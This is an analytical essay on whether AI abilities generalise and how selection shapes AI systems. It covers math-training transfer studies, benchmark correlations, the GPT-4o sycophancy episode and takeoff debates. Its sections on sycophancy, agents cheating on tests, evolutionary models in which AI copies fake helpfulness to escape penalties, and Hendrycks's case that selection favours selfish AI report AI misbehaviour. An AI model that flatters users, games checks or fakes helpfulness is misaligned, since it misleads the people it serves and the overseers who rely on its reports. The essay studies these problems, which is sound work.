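Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Log-perplexity therefore roughly indicates a model's general level but predicts particular skills poorly.

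Loss also doesn't capture a large part of what has made models better. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss, as Pachocki acknowledges. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Pachocki says the later stages draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. That may be right, but we can't use a score that barely changes to measure how much the later training added.

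OpenAI calculated these scores on its own computer code, but the models had trained on far more than code, so the scores don't show that skill at predicting code leads to skill at mathematics. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code worse than their general abilities would suggest, because of what they trained on. Models with different training data can therefore have the same score but different abilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar objection from Microsoft's AI chief, who said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

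### Training on mathematics alone

Reinforcement learning, or training from rewards, allows a more controlled test. Researchers can take a pretrained model, reward it only for correct answers to mathematical problems, and see whether it improves at anything else.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics. Most had failed to carry their gains over to other fields. Models that had learned from rewards consistently carried their gains over better than models that had learned by imitating worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning).

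Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, by both methods on the same mathematical problems. For imitation, they used solutions written by a larger model, keeping only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded only correct answers. They tested the trained models on four sets of mathematical problems, four sets of other reasoning problems (science, programming, planning and medicine), and four sets of tasks that require little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

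| Average score (%) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning improved in all three groups, while imitation more than halved the average on tasks that need little reasoning. But the transfer was less even than it looks from the averages. On the planning test, the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after reinforcement learning and to 68.6 after imitation. Some of that rise may come from learning to give answers in the form the test requires, since the original model had little training in answering questions. Without the planning test, the average for other reasoning still rises from 36.6 to 46.2 after reinforcement learning.

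Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the original score. On the tests that need little reasoning, the model that learned from rewards had an index of 29.3, meaning its relative gain was a little under a third of its relative gain in mathematics. Almost nine tenths of that index comes from one test of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Because the index divides by the original score, a test with a low starting score can account for most of it.

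Other experiments have produced less transfer, or none. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved performance on other mathematical tests but left programming and science almost unchanged at every model size. The largest models, with 14 billion parameters, became worse at a type of logic puzzle. By contrast, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. In a model that could already follow instructions, training on programming improved performance in most other fields. A model not yet trained to follow instructions picked up the rigid format of its programming exercises, so the tests often could not extract its answers to other questions.

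*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found that training small and medium-sized models on mathematics alone also raised their programming scores. Further training on programming alone raised those scores again, with little or no loss in mathematics. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that mathematics and programming each helped the other. It compared the models problem by problem and attributed the gains mainly to better reasoning, such as combining earlier steps more accurately, rather than to algebra or counting problems in the programming exercises. If that is right, the models learned something that applies outside mathematics and were not just doing more of what they had practised.

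### Why the same training helps one model and hurts another

Differences between tests and training methods could explain some of these conflicts, but not all of them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen model that Huan and colleagues had used and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. In each of 200 steps, the model attempted 512 problems 16 times each. Both models became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at everything.

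Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training. They used a language model to sort the answers by strategy, so that using algebra and searching through every possibility counted as different strategies even if both gave the same result. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Those strategies may not have been new, because if a model uses a strategy 5 per cent of the time, there is a 44 per cent chance that it won't appear in 16 attempts.

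Their explanation is that training changes how often a model chooses each strategy, and that the change carries over to other problems that resemble the training problems. In a simplified model with one training problem, the probability of choosing strategy z on a new problem becomes

π_new(z) ∝ π_old(z) × [q_new(z)/q_old(z)]^c

where q is the probability of choosing that strategy on the training problem and c measures how similar the two problems are to the model. Suppose a model uses algebra and exhaustive search equally often on both problems, and c is 0.5. If training raises algebra from 50 to 90 per cent on the training problem, it raises it from 50 to 75 per cent on the new one. That helps if the new problem needs algebra. If it is a puzzle that only a search can solve, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

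Two models with different starting habits can therefore respond differently to the same training. The theory also suggests why imitation does more damage. Reinforcement learning favours any strategy that leads to a correct answer, whereas imitation favours only the strategies in the worked solutions. A Qwen model had written those solutions. When Gemma imitated them, it became worse at everything outside mathematics, while Qwen kept or gained some abilities. The theory is a plausible explanation of these results rather than a proof, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies and a model much simpler than real ones.

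Cheng and colleagues also asked whether training had extended what the models could do or only made them more reliable. They measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. The most common result was that trained models solved more problems than the original model on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task where Qwen had done very poorly, both figures rose, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024. Training on mathematics can bring out an ability in another field that was almost absent, but more often it seems to narrow the set of strategies that the model uses.

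In all these experiments the reward covered a narrow range of tasks, but the model had already learned from text on almost every subject, so the experiments test what narrow training adds to a broad model. The Go programs come closer to testing narrow training from the start, and they never acquired broad abilities.

### Do abilities rise together?

If models generalise well, a model that is better at one task should be better at most others. The research group Epoch AI found roughly this when it compared how different benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematical benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

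Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores, chosen to account for as much of the variation between models as possible, accounted for about half of it. The weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark to 0.30 for difficult science questions, so a model with a high sum tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

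A second pattern was barely distinguishable from chance. Models at one end were good at agent tasks such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme models at that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the opposite end. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

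Benchmark scores correlate partly because models improve over time. A child's shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age, although neither causes the other. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, even if developers had to work on each ability separately. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to have higher correlations for this reason. To calculate the weighted sum, Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may make abilities look more closely linked than they are.

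The number of underlying abilities researchers find also depends on which tests and models they use. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two 2023 studies that reached different answers. One found a single general factor in language models' scores, while the other found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The blog argues that researchers would need a set of tests covering most relevant abilities to settle the question. Psychologists took decades to put together such a set for people.

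### Generalisation or a wider task range

A model could have broad abilities because it generalises from a small range of tasks, or because developers trained it on almost every kind of task. Epoch AI describes two hypothetical worlds that correspond closely to these explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one.

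Benchmark scores would look much the same whether training in one field improved performance in the others or developers had to train models in each field separately. Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second possibility, and thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks may be stronger evidence. If practice in one field improved every other field, developers would have less reason to pay for practice in each. Even so, they might buy specialised tasks and also benefit from generalisation between them.

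Performance on real work is similarly ambiguous. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Few of these projects resemble next-word prediction, but developers can train agents on similar work, and the score alone does not show how much of an agent's performance comes from such training.

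To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a task that was not in a model's training. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark and checking whether scores on it rise with scores on the others, but nobody outside the companies knows what their models were trained on. Open mathematical problems partly avoid this problem, because they have no published solutions to learn. OpenAI's results therefore require generalisation from known mathematics to new mathematics. They are weaker evidence of generalisation between fields, since mathematics is among the subjects models are trained on most.

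As OpenAI points out, research on training methods relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Practising it is therefore likely to be slower and more expensive for models. Researchers could ask models to invent a method as good as a recent human one, and compare models that already knew of the human method with models that didn't. If only the models that knew of it did well, that would fit the view that abilities depend on what training has covered, unless those models were also better in general.

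The transfer experiments favour a position between the two explanations. Practice in mathematics can improve programming or planning, so these abilities are not entirely separate. But it can also make them worse, and whether it helps or harms depends on the model, which would be hard to explain if one underlying ability governed everything. The broadest abilities have appeared in models with the broadest training, and none of these results shows that training on a narrow range of tasks can produce such abilities from scratch.

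Training on a wider range of tasks helps less with jobs that are hard to practise. Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI list is building nanotechnology, where developers could not let a system fail a million times, so one that succeeded would have to generalise far beyond its training. The same difficulty applies to Ngo's example of a chief executive, because the results of a decision may take years to appear and no company can go back and try the other option.

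## Is the real objective of AI to be useful to people?

Even when a job is hard to practise, developers know roughly what it would mean for a system to do it well. On the broad reading in the 2021 forum post, this usefulness is the real objective of AI systems and the counterpart of fitness in organisms. Like fitness, it requires many abilities, because people want help with almost everything. But usefulness is an objective that people intend, so it affects a model only when they act on it by choosing training signals, models and products.

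### Who does the selecting

Researchers try different data, rewards and training methods and keep what works. Companies decide which models to release, and users decide which products to keep using. Each new training run builds on these choices, which form a slower loop of selection outside training itself. Some people expect AI progress to be smooth because this selection for usefulness is so steady.

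OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop for GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. In the year after the model's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one model. They test this model on mathematics, programming and conversation, check its safety, and spend a lot of time talking to it. Finally, they give it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them. OpenAI therefore went through this loop every two or three months, whereas gradient descent can update a model many thousands of times in a single training run.

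Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. Even models trained from scratch can resemble old ones, because developers reuse the designs and data that worked before. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example from ordinary software. Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites, and people stopped using it. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

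### The comparison with animal breeding

Since people choose which AI systems to keep, the loop looks more like animal breeding than like natural selection. A farmer who wants more wool breeds from the sheep with the heaviest fleeces. If S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the flock's average, and h² is the heritable share of the variation in fleece weight, the next generation improves by

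R = h²S

This is Lande's equation for a single trait. If the flock averages 4 kg of wool, the chosen parents average 5 kg and h² is 0.3, the lambs will average about 4.3 kg of wool as adults.

A developer who releases the best of several candidate models is doing something similar to a breeder choosing which animals to breed. Both have to decide what counts as best, and both can select only on what they observe. They may also get changes they did not want, as when breeders selected pugs for flat faces and produced many dogs that struggle to breathe.

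A fleece is easier to judge than an answer, though. The farmer can weigh it, and a sheep cannot grow wool that is heavy only when it is weighed, but a language model can learn to give answers that look better to a rater than they are.

### Why usefulness is unlike fitness

A training signal can mismeasure usefulness. If a rater prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training makes similar wrong answers more likely. Fitness cannot be mismeasured like this, because it is how well a variant actually spreads. A reed warbler that raises a cuckoo chick has made a mistake, but the mistake changes the fitness of both birds, since the warbler has fewer descendants and the cuckoo has more.

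Usefulness also depends on who is judging. A chatbot that writes a student's essay is useful to the student that evening but perhaps not by the time of the exam, and the teacher may not find it useful at all. OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit all of them.

What people want from a model changes too. By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A drought on Daphne Major affects which finches survive whether or not anyone notices it, but a training signal stays the same until developers notice that people are using the model differently and change it. Until then, training continues to favour answers that suited earlier uses.

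### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

A rating can be a good proxy for usefulness at first and a bad one later. Suppose that an answer's rating is its usefulness plus its flattery, and that the two vary independently and by the same amount. An answer rated two points above the mean is then, on average, one point above the mean in both. Selecting for high ratings therefore makes answers more useful as well as more flattering. But once a model's answers are as useful as it can make them, only more flattery can raise their ratings.

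Something like this happened to GPT-4o after OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

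OpenAI treats its standard pre-release tests as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", and the new version's results generally looked good. The people in the A/B test also seemed to like it. No test at this stage tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

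The thumbs-up signal and the A/B test both recorded what users liked at the time, so the test was unlikely to catch a fault that the signal had helped to cause. The expert testers, who used a different standard, gave the only warning.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-5, was substantially less sycophantic.

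The episode gives some support to the broad reading, because OpenAI withdrew a high-scoring model as soon as it decided the model was bad for users. But the fix depended on people noticing the problem. A slight bias towards agreement is harder to notice than extreme flattery, so it could last much longer.

### Agents that cheat on tasks

Rewarding checkable answers avoids the problem of flattery, because flattery doesn't affect a program that tests code. But a model may pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by looking up a hidden answer key. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such unintended solutions that earn a high reward "reward hacking".

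In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

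Gray Swan considers even low rates of cheating a problem because agents have many opportunities to cheat in an ordinary day's work, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent cheats at 0.8 per cent of opportunities, independently each time, it has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

These rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model, with a cheating rate of 11 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the next most honest and 78 per cent for Grok. On Gray Swan's test, however, four OpenAI models cheated less than Claude Opus 5.5. The size of the gap between reward and usefulness is therefore uncertain, but both tests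 showed a gap, and on both some models cheated far more than others.

The variation suggests that developers can narrow the gap. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI said its improvements included better grading during reinforcement learning and changes to the pretraining data.

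### When all copies face the same verdict

Even if people's rewards measured usefulness perfectly, selection might not favour the most useful behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, such as when someone asks it to send a document that may be confidential. People reward completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent, and the agent cannot tell in advance which they will reward.

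The agent has many copies, which together form a lineage. In each generation, the same choice is right for all of them. Each copy that makes that choice produces a fixed number of new copies, m, and the rest produce none. A copy that always completes the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the best any single copy can do. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time people reward conduct, after five generations on average.

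A lineage that divides its copies between the two actions survives. If m is 2 and 80 per cent of the copies complete the task, the lineage's size is multiplied by 1.6 when people reward the task and by 0.4 when they reward conduct. The table shows a typical run of five generations, in four of which people reward the task.

| Share of copies that complete the task | Success rate of a single copy | Size of the lineage after five generations (start = 1) |
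|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.10 |
| 80% | 68% | 2.62 |
| 70% | 62% | 2.30 |

In general, if people reward the task with frequency p and a share f of the copies complete it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. The last two terms are the negative cross-entropy of a model that gives the task a probability of f, so a lineage grows fastest when it divides its copies the way a good text predictor divides its probabilities. The effect of a worse split compounds, so after 100 generations a lineage with 90 per cent of its copies on the task would typically be about 1 per cent as large as one with 80 per cent.

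If we count each success as one satisfied person, the fastest-growing lineage satisfies people 68 per cent of the time, when it could have satisfied them 80 per cent. The difference arises because the copies in a generation share one verdict. If each copy had its own customer and the customers judged independently, a lineage would grow fastest by always completing the task. If the verdict were shared in half of all generations, a lineage would grow fastest by completing the task 88 per cent of the time.

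Real AI systems are judged in both ways. One customer may stop using an agent that did a poor job, while a company may withdraw a whole version, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Such a withdrawal removes every copy, including any that behaved well, so dividing the copies would not help.

### Fixed and learned compromises

Brennan and colleagues then compare three ways for an agent to choose when situations differ. They simulate 144 situations that vary in how much the task matters and how much the rule matters, each on a scale from 0.25 to 3. People never reward breaking the rule in the 60 situations where it matters most, and they weigh the task against the rule in the rest.

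An agent that always completes the task does best in a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only for completion, because every copy gets the reward. In the simulated human environment, its lineage survives 1.6 generations on average. Success in such tests is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will fare with people.

Another option is to give the task and the rule fixed weights. The best-fitting weights make the probability of completing the task

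σ(2.18u_T − 2.98u_C)

where u_T is the importance of the task, u_C is the importance of the rule, and σ is the same function as in the loss for a reward model. If u_C is 2.5, people never want the agent to break the rule. The agent breaks it 0.5 per cent of the time when u_T is 1 and 29 per cent of the time when u_T is 3. Above 3.4, it breaks the rule more often than not, so an urgent enough request will get it to send a document it should never send. The designer could prevent this by giving the task no weight, but then the agent would complete at most half of its tasks, however important they were.

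A learning agent instead keeps a count for each situation. If it has encountered a situation n times and people rewarded the task k times, it completes the task with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n). After 139 encounters in which people never rewarded the task, the probability that it breaks the rule by completing the task is 1/141, or 0.7 per cent, however urgent the request. In the simulation, it needed about nine encounters with each situation to overtake the fixed weights. After 139, its growth rate was 0.005 below the best possible, compared with 0.074 below for the fixed weights.

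Later training can undo what the agent has learned. If people have rewarded the agent 100 times for following the rule in some situation, it takes about 100 rounds of training that rewards only completion before it favours finishing the task. But the first violation is more likely than not to come within 12 rounds. Small neural networks that trained only on the newest example broke the rule more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four completion-only rounds per situation, while one that also trained on its whole history broke it only 12 per cent of the time after 21 rounds.

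The training signal also mattered. Networks that learned to predict which action people would reward, and that kept their history, came close to people's compromises. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always choosing the action people rewarded more often. That is best for a single copy, but the lineage eventually dies out.

Brennan and colleagues do not claim that learning is always better than fixed weights, or that deployed language models behave like their small networks. Their agent can only obey or refuse, but a real assistant could ask whether the recipient is allowed to see the document. The most serious limit, given the evidence from GPT-4o and Gray Swan, is that people's verdicts in the mathematical model are always accurate and agents cannot influence them. Brennan and colleagues also warn that an agent learns to do what people reward, which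 may differ from what people ought to value.

### Selection for spreading

Hendrycks defines the fitness of an AI system as the degree to which it propagates, which is closer to biological fitness than usefulness is. Unlike whether a system is useful, whether it has spread is not a matter of opinion. Being useful can help a system spread, but so can seeming useful or being hard to replace. If a company can easily switch off one system but relies on another for its daily operations, the second is more likely to remain in use, even if the first does better work.

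His first premise is that competition will weaken human control over which systems spread. He expects companies that delegate more to AI to do better than those that check everything, and he expects some of them to tell their agents not to get caught breaking the law instead of telling them not to break it. His second premise is that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to do so. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

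The first premise is plausible as a trend, but people still make most of these choices. OpenAI chose to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that users had seemed to like. Published tests may also help careful buyers. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters he hoped its tracker would start a "race to the top" on safety. Such a race can reduce only the faults that the tests detect, and a company under pressure may still prefer an agent that finishes more work and occasionally cheats.

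The second premise is too strong as a general claim about evolution, since Hamilton's rule shows that selection can favour helping others if enough of the benefit goes to relatives. Hendrycks knows this and argues that the mechanisms behind animal cooperation are unlikely to make AI systems help people. That leaves open whether some other mechanism could.

### When selection favours helping people

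*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which selection can remove AI systems that help people. Each copy of an AI system either provides a service to people, which the paper calls alignment, or devotes all its resources to spreading. Providing the service lowers a copy's reproduction by a share c. If all AI systems benefit equally from a prosperous human population, the helpful ones reproduce less than their rivals and gain no advantage in return, so selection removes them.

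The outcome changes if people favour the systems that help them. Suppose that people identify helpful and unhelpful copies correctly with probability s, and that they give the copies they judge helpful extra resources worth a share B of normal reproduction. Full alignment then spreads if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's judgement in place of relatedness. If helping costs 5 per cent and the reward is worth 10 per cent, people have to judge correctly at least three quarters of the time.

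Alignment can also survive without such rewards, as a form of insurance. All the copies of a system may fail together because of a flaw in their shared parameters or a coordinated shutdown. If people then restore mainly the copies that were helpful, a lineage needs some helpful copies to recover, for the same reason that a lineage in the 80/20 example needs some copies that follow the rule. With a probability p of such a failure in each generation, selection favours a helpful share of

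f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

where a is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's capacity to restore it. A negative result means zero, and a result above 1 means that all the copies help.

If failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and the cost is 5 per cent, the helpful share is 40 per cent when people judge perfectly and AI systems cannot restore themselves. If people judge correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the share drops to 28 per cent, and below about 78 per cent accuracy it is zero. Even with perfect judgement, it falls to zero once a lineage's capacity to restore itself exceeds about 41 per cent of people's capacity to restore it. Selection therefore favours alignment only as long as people judge well and AI systems need them. Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to weaken. AI systems may become better at restoring themselves, and people may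 leave judging to others, since everyone shares much of the benefit.

Harsher punishment does not necessarily help. Suppose people reduce the reproduction of any copy they judge unhelpful, but misjudge 10 per cent of copies. Helping lowers a copy's reproduction by 10 per cent, while faking helpfulness well enough to avoid every penalty lowers it by 15 per cent. The table gives each type's reproduction as a share of the normal rate.

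| Penalty | Unhelpful | Helpful | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Unhelpful copies stay ahead if the penalty is weak. A very strong penalty favours copies that fake helpfulness, because people never catch them but sometimes punish helpful copies by mistake. Helpful copies do best only with penalties between about 12 and 56 per cent, and more accurate judgement would widen this range. Developers therefore have a reason to improve the test for sycophancy or cheating before increasing the penalty for failing it.

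Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody has good estimates of the quantities in them. Their model also leaves out the companies that build and sell AI systems, although these companies currently do much of the selecting. Within the model, people can impose alignment by controlling which systems may spread, but it lasts only if they keep favouring helpful systems afterwards. If helping reduces a system's copying rate by 5 per cent, failures are rare and people stop distinguishing between systems, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful copies falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao estimate that one human generation currently spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

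## Could AI abilities jump as human abilities did when selection changed?

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI abilities should grow smoothly, although human abilities did not. His reason was that developers try to make AI useful, whereas natural selection was never directed at making apes intelligent. He was answering Yudkowsky's long-standing argument from human ancestry.

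### The argument from human ancestry

Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor only a few million years ago, and natural selection has acted on both lines since. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's but seems to work in much the same way. Yet only humans build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the world.

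He treats this as evidence about minds in general. Natural selection can change only a limited number of genes in such a short time. If those changes gave people so many abilities at once, a small improvement to a mediocre mind can produce a very capable one. AI developers might find such an improvement and could then run the improved system on 100 times as much hardware, which natural selection could not do with a brain. AI could therefore go from below human level to far above it very quickly, with little warning from earlier systems.

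### Christiano's explanation of the leap

Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, thinks the leap in human abilities may reflect how evolution works more than how minds work. He argues that making technology, doing science and building up culture do little to help a chimpanzee survive and reproduce, so selection hardly acted on these abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved them could therefore go unused for a long time. Selection can also shift quickly when a species or its surroundings change, and an ability that made little difference can then become very valuable.

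Lande's equation gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose that foraging and teaching vary equally among some apes, and that the heritable correlation between them is 0.1. While selection favours only foraging and improves it by one unit, teaching improves by 0.1 units as a side effect. If selection then favours only teaching, and is equally strong, teaching improves by one unit in the same time, ten times as fast as before.

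Christiano offers a version of the argument for people who prefer to say that evolution always optimises for fitness. In this version, evolution cannot favour skills on the basis of how much they will matter to later generations. Intelligence also benefits human groups enormously, but selection acts on individuals, who gain very little by passing on what they know.

AI developers, by contrast, will select for usefulness throughout. Christiano accepts that a single training run can suddenly start to favour an ability it had ignored, but he saw no such shift across the machine-learning community as a whole. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise smoothly. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gives the analogy of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it far faster than most beginners. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a jump, but only because the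 physicist had been focused on physics until then.

If this explanation is plausible, the human leap is weaker evidence that minds improve abruptly than it looks. Suppose someone thinks the explanation would have a 50 per cent chance of being true if minds improve smoothly. The leap would then have at least a 50 per cent chance of happening even with smooth improvement, so it can at most double the odds that minds improve abruptly. Someone who began with odds of one to four (20 per cent) should end up no higher than one to two (33 per cent).

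Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast. He defines it as a takeoff in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. He also gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

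### Yudkowsky's answer

In a September 2021 reply, Yudkowsky agreed that progress towards general ability should look somewhat different when developers aim for it. But he argued that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people had produced a brain that could also build power plants. He concluded that at least one small change to a chimpanzee-like mind leads to very broad ability, whatever evolution was selecting for at the time.

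He also denied that smooth progress in a technology leads to smooth progress in its effects. His example is a nuclear pile, in which each neutron may release others. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to almost nothing after 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.001, they become about 22 million. An AI system that helps to improve itself might cross a similar threshold.

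Christiano replied that large jumps usually come from fields with little investment. AlphaGo, for example, improved sharply on earlier Go programs when a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. He expected few such cheap gains to remain in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars.

The nuclear example shows that a jump is possible without a jump in the underlying technology. We can't infer from it where the threshold for AI lies, or how useful AI will be before reaching it. Christiano's point about investment is a reason to think a jump is less likely, but it depends on developers looking in the right places.

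### Could developers make evolution's mistake?

Ngo's 2020 essay focuses on that condition. He thought it 50 per cent likely that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, but only 30 per cent likely that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If Christiano's argument needs both claims and they are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of working. But Ngo considered the whole question so speculative that he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

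The first claim is harder to interpret than it looks, because Yudkowsky also believes that a simple change produced humans. Ngo later explained that he meant a change that moderate selection could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, and that would help the animals even if their other abilities stayed the same. He considered three reasons why other species lack advanced culture:

| Explanation | Ngo's credence |
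|---|---|
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% |
| Cultural skills are not very useful until other mental and social skills are near human level | 40% |
| Cultural skills are too complex for such species to acquire | 15% |

The 45 per cent explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Without a listener, language is useless to a speaker, and listeners may be deceived or fail to return a favour, so selection on individuals might not favour it. But chimpanzees help one another in other ways, which suggests that selection can overcome these obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives.

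If cultural skills become useful only near human level, the jump comes from culture itself. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability q and passes it to one other learner. The chain lasts 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, including the one that fails. That is 10 attempts when q is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore let a species build up far more knowledge, even if selection had favoured culture all along.

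On the second claim, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers have overlooked powerful ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. Such oversights could matter more as computing power grows, because researchers who find a missed idea later can immediately apply it with far more computing power. Ngo was unsure how often this would happen, since steady growth in computing power might also smooth out the effects of irregular discoveries.

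His other worry was that developers might not be able to train for the abilities they want. He thought they could plausibly build general AI by optimising for the most easily measured tasks that seem to need intelligence and hoping the skills generalise. Developers would then want usefulness, but training would select for something else, much as evolution did.

Shah objected that developers don't have to be clever for progress to be smooth, as long as they keep judging systems by their usefulness. He expected that if people bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, the monkeys would improve much more smoothly than human ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that the monkeys' progress would be about as abrupt as our ancestors' was. If Ngo is right, the jump depends on how abilities fit together as well as on what is selected.

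### The bottleneck between generations

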